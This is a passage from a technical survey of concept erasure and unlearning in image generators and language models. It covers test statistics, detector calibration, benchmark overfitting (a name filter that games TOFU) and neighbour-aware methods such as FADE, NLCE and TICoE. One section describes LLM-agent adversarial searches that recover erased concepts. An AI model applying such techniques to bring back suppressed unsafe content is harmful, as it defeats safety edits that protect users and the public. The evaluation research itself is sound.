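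Removing all weak prompts can make an edit look more harmful than it is. If a tester keeps only prompts on which the unedited model succeeds five times out of five, a prompt with a true success rate of 80% still passes a third of the time. It will then seem to get worse in the next run, even without an edit. A second run of the unedited model on the selected prompts gives a fairer baseline. Saha and colleagues also use the same random seeds for the original and edited models, so each edited picture has an unedited counterpart.

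### Validating the detector

The detector needs a test of its own, on outputs that people have labelled. Suppose it recognises a share a of real cars and reports a car in a share b of pictures without one. If the true survival rate is t, the detector will report

observed rate = a·t + b·(1 − t)

Suppose the detector reports a car in 90% of pictures that contain one (a) and in 5% of pictures that don't (b). A model that never draws a car will then still appear to draw one in 5% of pictures. If the observed rate is 12%, the true rate is about 8%, or (12 − 5) / (90 − 5).

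The labelled sample should include outputs from the edited model, because a and b may change if editing distorts pictures or makes answers strange. For text, it should also include nonsense, such as the collapsed answers that Li, Wang and colleagues observed, since the usual scores count it as forgetting. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* reports that its language-model judge, with careful prompting and calibration, agreed closely with human experts. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) compares scores on how faithfully they reflect a model's knowledge and how robust they are, but describes faithfulness and robustness as minimum requirements.

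### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose an edited model draws no cars in response to 20 different prompts about inside neighbours. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁰, which is 5% when p is about 14%. (A common shortcut, 3 divided by the number of prompts, gives 15%.) The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore roughly one prompt in seven. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 prompts without a failure, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300.

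Measuring damage requires even more pictures, because both models' results are uncertain. If the original model draws a bus in 90 of 100 pictures and the edited model in 80 of 100, the 95% interval for the drop runs from about 0 to 20 points. With 500 pictures from each model at the same rates, the interval narrows to about 6 to 14 points. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* uses 500 pictures per object.

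These calculations assume that the results are independent, but pictures from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. SEE has 64 prompts per object and four pictures per prompt, or 256 pictures per object. If the correlation between pictures from one prompt were 0.5, those 256 would give only as much information as about 100 independent pictures. More pictures of taxis also can't show what happens to racing cars, so new neighbours usually add more information than new pictures of old ones.

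A large test also produces false alarms. If a tester checks 40 undamaged neighbours separately at 95% confidence, about two will seem to have changed. A fresh run on those two will usually show whether the change is real.

### Reading the pattern

The scores for the target, the inside neighbours and the outside neighbours are most useful side by side:

| Target | Inside neighbours | Outside neighbours | Likely diagnosis |
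|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | Suppressed | Intact | The edit matches the concept, as far as the test reaches |
| Suppressed | Survive | Intact | Under-erasure: the edit depends on the target's wording or form |
| Suppressed | Suppressed | Damaged, but distant concepts intact | Over-erasure: the edit covers more than the concept |
| Suppressed | Survive | Damaged, but distant concepts intact | Both: the edit follows some similarity other than the chosen boundary |
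| Suppressed | Suppressed | Damaged, and distant concepts too | The model is merely broken, or refuses everything |
| Survives | Survive | Intact | The edit is too weak or did not take effect |
| Survives | Survive | Damaged | The edit causes damage without removing the concept |
| Survives | Suppressed | Intact or damaged | Probably a fault in the labels, prompts or detector |

Reading a few dozen of the broken model's outputs is usually enough to tell whether it refuses, produces nonsense or answers fluently but wrongly. EraseBench's results for "seal", where the labels overlap, came close to the pattern in the last row, which looks impossible.

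### Two methods with the same score

In this invented example, two methods erase "car" equally well by every summary score:

| Measure | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| "Car" suppressed | 95% | 95% |
| Close inside neighbours suppressed (automobile, red car) | 90% | 95% |
| Distant inside neighbours suppressed (taxi, racing car) | 30% | 85% |
| Close outside neighbours intact (bus, truck) | 85% | 30% |
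| Distant outside neighbours intact (bicycle, train) | 95% | 90% |
| All inside neighbours suppressed | 60% | 90% |
| All outside neighbours intact | 90% | 60% |
| Ordinary mean of target, inside and outside | 81.7 | 81.7 |
| Harmonic mean of target, inside and outside | 78.3 | 78.3 |

Method A leaves most taxis and racing cars in place, while method B destroys most buses and trucks. Swapping 60 and 90 changes neither mean. The harmonic mean penalises imbalance but doesn't show which score is lower. It would also be 78.3 for a third method with 72% on both kinds of neighbour.

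The choice between A and B depends on λ, the weight given to damage relative to suppression. Counting only the neighbours, A scores 60 − 10λ and B scores 90 − 40λ, so they tie when λ is 1. Someone removing a hazard might set λ to 0.2, in which case B scores higher, 82 to 58. Someone who cares more about side effects might set λ to 2, and then A scores higher, 40 to 10.

Combined scores can also give neighbours too little weight. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* takes the harmonic mean of five measures, each divided by the unedited model's score. The measures are suppression of the concept, accuracy on similar subjects, MMLU accuracy and two scores from AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions. If accuracy on similar subjects halved and the other four measures stayed at 1, the combined score would fall by only 17%, from 1 to 5 / (4 + 2), or 0.83.

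A developer who needs a single ranking can set a limit on damage and compare suppression among the methods that stay within it, as in the tests of MANCE. The limit should apply to the worst band of outside neighbours, not to their average. If the original model scores 100% and the limit is 20 points of damage in each band, method A qualifies and method B doesn't.

### When the test becomes the target

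Researchers can tune their methods to a published list of neighbours, and the list then becomes another proxy. They have a considerable incentive to do so. Of 72 unlearning papers from 2024 that Thaker and colleagues examined, 82% used a forget set and a retain set. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31%.

They also showed that a simple filter can do well on such a test. Nearly every TOFU question or answer contains the author's full name, so the filter searches for the names to forget and replaces any match with a refusal. It handled at least 99.7% of the forget questions correctly and left all of the retained ones alone. It failed on one question-answer pair, which contained only a surname. The filter removes nothing from the model, and it would miss anyone described without their full name.

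ECO's classifier for WMDP had learned an even less relevant cue, the line that the evaluation software put before each question to name its subject. For harmless questions, that line generally included the word "college". Without the line, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than chance. The classifier had been trained on the test questions instead of the benchmark's forget texts, so the usual procedure would not have exposed the problem.

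Generating new neighbours for every evaluation makes this kind of fitting harder. Rinberg and colleagues present RippleBench mainly as a tool for doing this, and it can build a graded test around any concept that Wikipedia covers. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) generated new texts related in meaning to the forget set and scored unlearned models on both. Scores on the two sets differed substantially across three models, three datasets and two unlearning methods. So a good score on the original texts need not extend to related ones, although these results don't show how often ordinary users would run into the difference.

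Questions from the same generator share patterns. In RippleBench, for example, B and C are the correct answers more often than the other options. A developer with access to the generator can produce thousands of practice questions with the same patterns. Fresh tests also make results harder to compare, because one set of questions may be easier than another, so methods should be compared on the same set.

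The questions in a secret test set are fixed and hidden from developers, but the set still becomes less reliable with use if developers can see their scores. Suppose 50 versions of a method all have a true success rate of 80%, and each is tested on 100 independent prompts of the same kind. The best will score about 89% by luck. Limiting the number of attempts and regularly replacing the set both reduce this problem. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the boundary, which matters when experts disagree about whether virology falls inside it. Publishing the rules for the boundary and a few sample questions, and releasing the full set after its last use, would partly solve this.

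Adaptive tests use each result to choose the next test. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for testing image generators in which one language-model agent proposes a way to test for the erased concept and another criticises the proposal, using summaries of earlier research. A third agent writes the code, a detector evaluates the pictures, and a summary of the outcome goes into the next round. The default is ten rounds of ten pictures each.

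The system found failures in nearly every setting tested. For models edited with ESD, at least one picture showed the concept in 69% of rounds after 100 epochs of training, 68% after 200 and 39% after 500. Part of the last drop may come from the test itself, because the share of rounds in which the code ran successfully also fell, from 92% after 200 epochs to 71% after 500.

The system searches for prompts that fail, so these percentages don't measure how often erasure fails in ordinary use. A round also counts as failed if even one of its ten pictures is flagged, so with a false alarm rate of 5% per picture, a perfectly erased concept would still appear to return in about 40% of rounds. Most importantly for neighbours, the main scores count only whether the target returns. A broken model would therefore pass, and the lower rate after 500 epochs could reflect better erasure, wider damage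 or both. The same kind of search could look for damaged outside neighbours if its detector compared the edited model's pictures with the original's.

An adaptive search is the best way to find kinds of inside neighbour that nobody had listed. The tester then needs a fresh random sample of each kind to estimate how often those neighbours survive erasure. Deliberate attacks recover more information than ordinary prompts do, and *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) cautions that passing a benchmark is not in itself evidence that the information is inaccessible.

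## Erasure methods that train on neighbouring concepts

If an edit damages buses because nothing in its objective mentions them, an obvious remedy is to add them to the objective. Methods of this kind usually minimise something like

L = E + λ·(average of ‖ε′(c) − ε₀(c)‖² over N)

where E falls as the target disappears, ε₀ and ε′ are the predictions of the original and edited models, and N is a set of neighbours to keep. UCE already accepts such a list, but an editor has to write it. Newer methods choose the neighbours automatically.

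*Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (Bui, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) protects whichever concept the edit currently disturbs most, so the protected concept can change during training. In effect, the method replaces the average with a maximum over a pool of candidate concepts. It doesn't rely on similarity, which can't predict asymmetric damage. But erasing "car" probably disturbs "automobile" and "taxi" more than "bus", so the method would protect them unless someone kept them out of the pool. Concepts missing from the pool get no direct protection.

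### FADE, step by step

*Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models* (Thakral, Glaser and colleagues, 2025) introduces FADE (Fine-grained Attenuation for Diffusion Erasure), which protects the classes that look most like the target. To find these classes, FADE generates pictures of every class in a dataset, such as all its dog breeds, and averages the CLIP vectors of each class's pictures. It then selects the five classes whose averages are most similar to the target's. For the Welsh springer spaniel, these are the Brittany spaniel, English springer, English setter, cocker spaniel and Sussex spaniel.

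FADE then trains a small low-rank update for 500 steps. Let z be the edited model's prediction for the target, t the original model's prediction for the target, n its prediction for a neighbour and e its prediction for a neutral prompt. The three losses are

L_erase = max(0, average of ‖z − n‖² − average of ‖z − t‖² + δ)

L_guide = ‖z − e‖²

L_keep = average of ‖n′ − n‖²

where n′ is the edited model's prediction for the neighbour. The first loss is zero once z is closer to the neighbours than to the old target by a margin δ. The second draws z towards a neutral picture, and the third keeps the neighbours as they were. The default weights are 3, 50 and 1,000.

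While L_erase is above zero, its gradient with respect to z is 2(t̄ − n̄), where the bars denote averages. Setting the weighted gradients of the first two losses to zero gives

z = e + 0.06·(n̄ − t̄)

ESD subtracts everything the target's name adds to the picture, including features that one spaniel breed shares with another. FADE subtracts only the difference between the target and its neighbours, so it should damage the neighbours less, even without L_keep.

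The experiments don't fully fit this account. With L_guide alone, a classifier still recognised the Welsh springer in 68% of pictures, even though that loss is smallest when the target's name has no effect. Without L_keep, the classifier recognised the target in 75% of pictures, and its accuracy on neighbours fell from 93% to 80%. Most of the resulting fall in the combined score comes from failed erasure, although Thakral and colleagues interpret it as evidence that L_keep protects neighbours. The score is a harmonic mean, so it would be only about 40 even if neighbour accuracy returned to 93%. The losses evidently interact, and the test covers only one breed.

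### FADE's results on its own five neighbours

Thakral and colleagues erased three dog breeds, three flowers and three birds from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. A classifier fine-tuned on generated pictures checked the target and its five neighbours. Forty people also judged the same nine targets, each with its three nearest neighbours. These are averages over the nine targets:

| Method | Target erased, classifier | Neighbours kept, classifier | Target erased, people | Neighbours kept, people |
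|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 100.0% | 21.4% | 73.3% | 37.2% |
| Concept Ablation | 62.6% | 68.9% | 30.1% | 53.1% |
| SPM | 69.7% | 77.9% | 40.8% | 61.7% |
| UCE | 99.4% | 44.8% | not tested | not tested |
| FADE | 99.9% | 93.3% | 51.9% | 69.6% |

(Concept Ablation trains the model to treat the target as a broader concept, here "dog", "flower" or "bird".)

FADE comes close to solving the problem according to the classifier. But the five neighbours it was scored on are the same five in its training objective, so the score measures how well FADE fits its own retain set. The comparison with UCE is also uneven, because Thakral and colleagues gave UCE only the broader category to preserve, although it could have preserved the same five breeds. The table therefore doesn't show how much of FADE's advantage comes from its losses and how much from a better list of concepts to preserve.

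The human judgements are much less favourable. People found the target erased in only 52% of FADE's pictures, compared with 73% of ESD's. Some of FADE's apparent failures may be pictures of another breed, because many people would struggle to distinguish a Welsh springer from a Brittany spaniel, even after seeing real examples. But that can't be the whole explanation, given ESD's higher figure. FADE's pictures apparently stay closer to what it was meant to erase.

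### Breeds outside the training list

To test transfer, Thakral and colleagues extended the evaluation from the 5 nearest classes to the nearest 10 and then the nearest 100, 95 of which were not used in training. Accuracy stayed above 75% for both seen and unseen classes. It was generally lowest for the closest classes, even though they were in the training set.

The edit therefore doesn't damage every class beyond the five listed. The classes ranked sixth to tenth have CLIP similarities of about 88% to 93% with the target. Thakral and colleagues found that retention breaks down at 78% similarity for ESD and 80% for Receler, so FADE probably protects these unseen classes better than either method would.

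But every unseen class in this test is further from the target than every seen one. Damage falls with distance under most methods, so good results on the hundredth-nearest breed may owe little to training on the five nearest. Leaving the second- and fourth-nearest breeds out of training and then testing on them would test whether the protection extends to unseen classes as close to the target as the seen ones.

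Some neighbours also lose much more accuracy than the average shows. When FADE erased the Barberton daisy, accuracy fell from 93.5% to 77.5% on gazania, its fourth-nearest flower, but only from 99.2% to 95.2% on the oxeye daisy, its nearest. Both flowers were in the training set, so similarity rank predicts the damage imperfectly even among the listed neighbours.

The evaluation doesn't test whether subtypes of the target survive erasure. The targets are single breeds and species, and the prompts use their names. None of the prompts describe a Welsh springer puppy, or a red-and-white spaniel without the breed's name. For a broader target, the selection rule could even cause under-erasure. If the class list contained "taxi" and "hatchback", they would probably be among the five classes nearest to "car", and FADE would train the model to keep them.

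### Restoring what the target shares with its neighbours

*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) presents NLCE, a method that uses neighbouring concepts without gradient training. NLCE searches Wikipedia titles for concepts whose embeddings resemble the target's, discards abstract or rarely viewed ones, and ranks the rest by how similar their generated pictures are to the target's.

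NLCE has three stages. The first changes how the generator reads the prompt. If P_F projects an embedding onto the target's directions and P_N projects it onto the neighbours' directions, the new embedding is

x′ = x − βP_F x + γP_N P_F x

The first subtraction removes the target's directions, as in the projection methods described earlier. The last term adds back the part of the removed vector that lies along the neighbours' directions. The second stage finds the parts of the picture that words related to the target still influence, and reduces the attention to those words there. The third stage sets the model's internal features to zero wherever that influence exceeds a threshold.

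A two-dimensional example shows the effect of the first stage. Let the target be (1, 0), a listed neighbour (0.8, 0.6) and an unlisted one (0.8, −0.6), with β and γ both 1. The table gives the length of each concept's new vector along its original direction. Each length was 1 before the edit.

| Concept | Target's direction removed | Shared part restored |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | 0.64 |
| Listed neighbour | 0.36 | 1.00 |
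| Unlisted neighbour | 0.36 | 0.54 |

The listed neighbour recovers completely along its own direction, and the unlisted one recovers partly. In this simplified case, the step that protects the listed neighbour also changes the target's vector to (0.64, 0.48), which points in exactly the same direction as that neighbour's.

Shi and colleagues erased two flowers and two dog breeds, one at a time, and tested the rest of a set of 34 flowers or 94 breeds. Each type had 25 pictures. They compared NLCE with GLoCE, an earlier method that also limits edits to part of the picture, and with several others including RECE:

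| Erased | Target left: GLoCE | RECE | NLCE | Others kept: GLoCE | RECE | NLCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpine sea holly | 32% | 0% | 0% | 78.9% | 64.9% | 82.1% |
| Camellia | 92% | 0% | 12% | 78.6% | 70.2% | 84.2% |
| Chesapeake Bay retriever | 84% | 0% | 16% | 74.5% | 61.5% | 79.1% |
| Bluetick | 28% | 0% | 0% | 73.6% | 73.3% | 75.9% |

NLCE keeps more of the other classes than any method in the comparison, but these averages include both near and distant classes, and both neighbours that NLCE used and ones it didn't. The list of neighbours for the bluetick, a hunting hound, includes the beagle and basset hound, which are both in the Stanford Dogs dataset, and Huckleberry Hound, a cartoon character. The list for the alpine sea holly includes a sixteenth-century ship (Flor de la Mar) and a hill in Kansas (Mount Sunflower).

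NLCE did surprisingly well on the sea holly given such a poor list. SLD, which steers the generator away from a concept without using a neighbour list, also removed the flower completely and kept 81.6% of the others. The experiments on flowers and dogs always include the neighbour term, and varying γ between 0.8 and 1.2 did not change accuracy on the retained classes. The neighbour list may therefore have contributed little to the result.

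When erasing ten breeds at once, NLCE kept 91.9% of the others, more than when it erased only one. This may be because, with multiple targets, it first checks which of them appear in the prompt and applies only the corresponding edits. A request for an unrelated breed may then pass through an unedited model. Like the classifier in REACT, this check protects neighbours outside the target set well but leaves knowledge of the targets in the model.

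Poorly chosen neighbours can also weaken erasure. For the dog breed "Chow", the search returned unrelated names, including the restaurant chain Chi-Chi's and the business executive Shou Zi Chew, and erasure failed to remove the breed. Searching for "Chow (Dog Breed)" returned other dogs, a list that Shi and colleagues consider much more reliable.

### Replacement by a close relative

After NLCE erased the alpine sea holly, requests for it produced pictures that a classifier labelled as Mexican aster, clematis or oxeye daisy. Shi and colleagues note that the pictures still resembled the original flower but looked more like these other flowers. They conclude that the model had redirected the request to nearby categories.

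One would expect this result from a method that restores the features a target shares with its neighbours. The method succeeds if the aim is to remove one species and keep the model able to draw flowers. The replacement is not the target species, and a plausible flower may be more useful than a blank or distorted picture. Someone who wanted the sea holly for a botanical guide would still be misled, unless the program indicated the substitution.

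For other targets, the same behaviour would be a failure. A model that produces a taxi when asked for a car has only moved to an inside neighbour. If the target is one model of rifle, producing a different rifle meets the literal request for erasure but doesn't help someone trying to stop pictures of weapons. Replacing a named celebrity with a close lookalike could still harm the celebrity. A tester therefore has to check both whether the replacement falls outside the concept and whether it shares the property that made the target unwanted.

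A forced-choice classifier can't settle either question, because the sea holly counts as erased as soon as another flower scores slightly higher. People who know the plants would need to judge whether the sea holly is really gone. FADE's poor results with human judges may partly reflect the same problem, although Thakral and colleagues didn't test this.

Redirecting the target to a related concept can damage other related concepts. Using Concept Ablation, Thakral and colleagues redirected the Welsh springer to an English springer instead of a generic dog. The erasure improved, but accuracy on neighbouring breeds fell from 66.7% to 61.4%. Erasure can also accidentally turn a neighbour into something else. After ESD or Receler erased the blanket flower, the prompt "Black-eyed Susan flower" produced a girl with a black eye.

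### Erasing many concepts under a shared parent

Listing neighbours becomes harder as the number of targets grows, since one target's neighbour may be another target. In *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) group related targets under a parent concept, such as "bird" for a jay, a macaw and a bald eagle, and try to preserve the parent. They cluster the targets by CLIP similarity and use a language model to name each parent.

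For each group, the method adds a product of two small matrices, AB, to an attention weight matrix W. An input h then produces the output

W′h = Wh + ABh

The method chooses B so that Bh is zero for embeddings describing the parent, and trains only A. In principle, the edit therefore can't change the output for "bird" at this layer, however strongly it suppresses macaws. This guarantee weakens when the method merges the groups' updates into a single matrix, because that matrix only approximates them. The guarantee also covers only the parent's name and descriptions, not every other bird.

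Tu and colleagues erased 30 objects, 30 celebrities and four terms for sexual content together, then tested 100 retained objects and 100 retained celebrities. With their method, recognition of erased objects was 4.2%, compared with 9.2% for MACE. Recognition of retained objects was 65.0%, compared with 50.6% for MACE, and recognition of retained celebrities was 83.4%, compared with 78.5%. The retained objects included close relatives of erased ones, such as the hummingbird and toucan, but also a pool table and a pineapple, and the paper has no separate score for the relatives.

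The final merging step also preserves a set of general captions and unrelated concepts. The paper doesn't specify whether the 100 retained objects are among them, so we can't assume those objects were held out.

The hierarchy itself contributes less than the comparison with MACE suggests. Freezing a random B raised the parents' CLIP score from 25.19 to 26.08, and choosing B to protect the parent raised it only slightly more, to 26.21, so most of the gain came from restricting the update. Grouped updates gave almost the same accuracy on retained concepts as separate updates for each concept, so grouping mainly saves storage.

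If erasure preserves the parent concept, a model asked for "a bird" may still draw a bald eagle, which it was supposed to forget. Tu and colleagues measure how well pictures match the parent's name, but not how often they show an erased member of that category.

Even with the improved method, the damage grows quickly with the number of targets. These are the recognition rates for the retained objects:

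| Concepts erased | MACE | Hierarchy method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 objects | 92.87% | 93.38% |
| 10 objects and 10 celebrities | 81.25% | 87.00% |
| 20 objects | 79.87% | 82.50% |
| 20 objects and 20 celebrities | 59.12% | 73.88% |

When the number of erased objects doubles, MACE's score drops by 13 points and the hierarchy method's by nearly 11. With MACE, also erasing ten celebrities harms the retained objects almost as much as erasing ten more objects, so similarity to the targets can't explain all of the damage, and a list of close neighbours would miss some of it.

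### Training on variants of the target

The methods so far use neighbours mainly to prevent over-erasure. TICoE, the method in *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), addresses under-erasure by adding variants of the target to the forget side. A language model writes a set of prompts, which for "church" includes "gothic church" and "ancient stone church".

At each training step, TICoE takes the embeddings e₁ to e_N of these prompts and forms a random mixture

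e_c = w₁e₁ + … + w_N e_N

in which the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. It may add a little noise to the mixture. It also takes a generated picture of the target, adds diffusion noise to it, and combines features of the picture at several scales. The edited model then learns to suppress the target for this text and picture together, using the same reversed guidance as ESD.

The mixtures cover the space between the listed prompts, whereas SEE's progressive erasure removed listed variants of "couch" one at a time. But a mixture of Gothic and stone churches can't fall outside the range of the listed prompts, so the erasure of a subtype outside that range depends on how the rest of the network generalises.

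To measure outside neighbours, Li and colleagues chose objects that resemble the target in shape or context. They erased "gun" and "tench" separately and tested three neighbours for each:

| Erased | Neighbour to keep | Unedited | ESD | UCE | Co-Erasing | TICoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | Phone | 98.0% | 79.6% | 93.9% | 53.1% | 95.9% |
| Gun | Camera | 92.5% | 68.3% | 87.3% | 39.7% | 92.1% |
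| Gun | Umbrella | 96.3% | 92.6% | 94.4% | 55.6% | 96.3% |
| Tench | Dolphin | 100.0% | 94.5% | 90.9% | 87.3% | 98.2% |
| Tench | Whale | 97.8% | 75.6% | 75.6% | 60.0% | 95.5% |
| Tench | Goldfish | 98.2% | 75.9% | 59.6% | 48.2% | 96.3% |

Co-Erasing, an earlier method that also combines text and pictures, damages all six neighbours the most, so adding pictures isn't enough to make an edit precise. TICoE loses at most about 2 points on each neighbour. Its objective has no term that protects them, which makes this a fairer test of transfer than FADE's score on its five training classes. The test is still limited because some of the neighbours aren't very close to the target. Goldfish are close to tench, but cameras and umbrellas are much easier to distinguish from guns than a toy pistol or a crossbow would be.

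There is less evidence on inside neighbours. In one example, TICoE suppresses weapon-like features for the prompt "a futuristic plasma rifle", while methods that use only text leave some of them. This is encouraging, but showing how far suppression extends requires testing on a set of subtypes kept out of the prompt list.

### Does better coverage close the gap?

One view is that erasure fails on neighbouring concepts because the method uses too few of them as examples, and that better coverage will eventually remove these failures. The experiments partly support this view. FADE preserves many breeds it never trained on, and TICoE preserves cameras and goldfish without listing them. In the earlier example of a linear edit, listing "bus" also protected "minibus". A well-chosen example can protect other concepts because neighbours share features.

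The opposing view is that each list only moves the failures to the concepts it omits. The same linear example supports this, because listing "bus" increased the change to "truck". Learn the Inference also left most of the damage on other questions about the edited subject in place, and its objective didn't include those questions. If this view were strictly true, accuracy after FADE would have fallen sharply just beyond the fifth class, but it didn't. Accuracy could still fall among equally close classes that the list leaves out.

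The evidence on outside neighbours supports a position between the two views. Lists reduce the damage, and some of the benefit extends beyond them, but the closest classes remain the most vulnerable. These experiments don't properly test either view for inside neighbours. Adding more outside neighbours can't teach a model that a taxi is a car, and selecting them by similarity alone may preserve the taxi.

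A more informative experiment would take the ten classes closest to a target, train on five chosen at random, and repeat with other random choices. Each class would be listed in some runs and not in others, which would separate the benefit of listing it from the effect of its distance from the target. The same design could hold out half of a target's subtypes. If the method handled unlisted classes and subtypes nearly as well as listed ones, better coverage would be closing the gap. If a large difference persisted as the lists grew, the gap would have moved to the concepts left off the lists.
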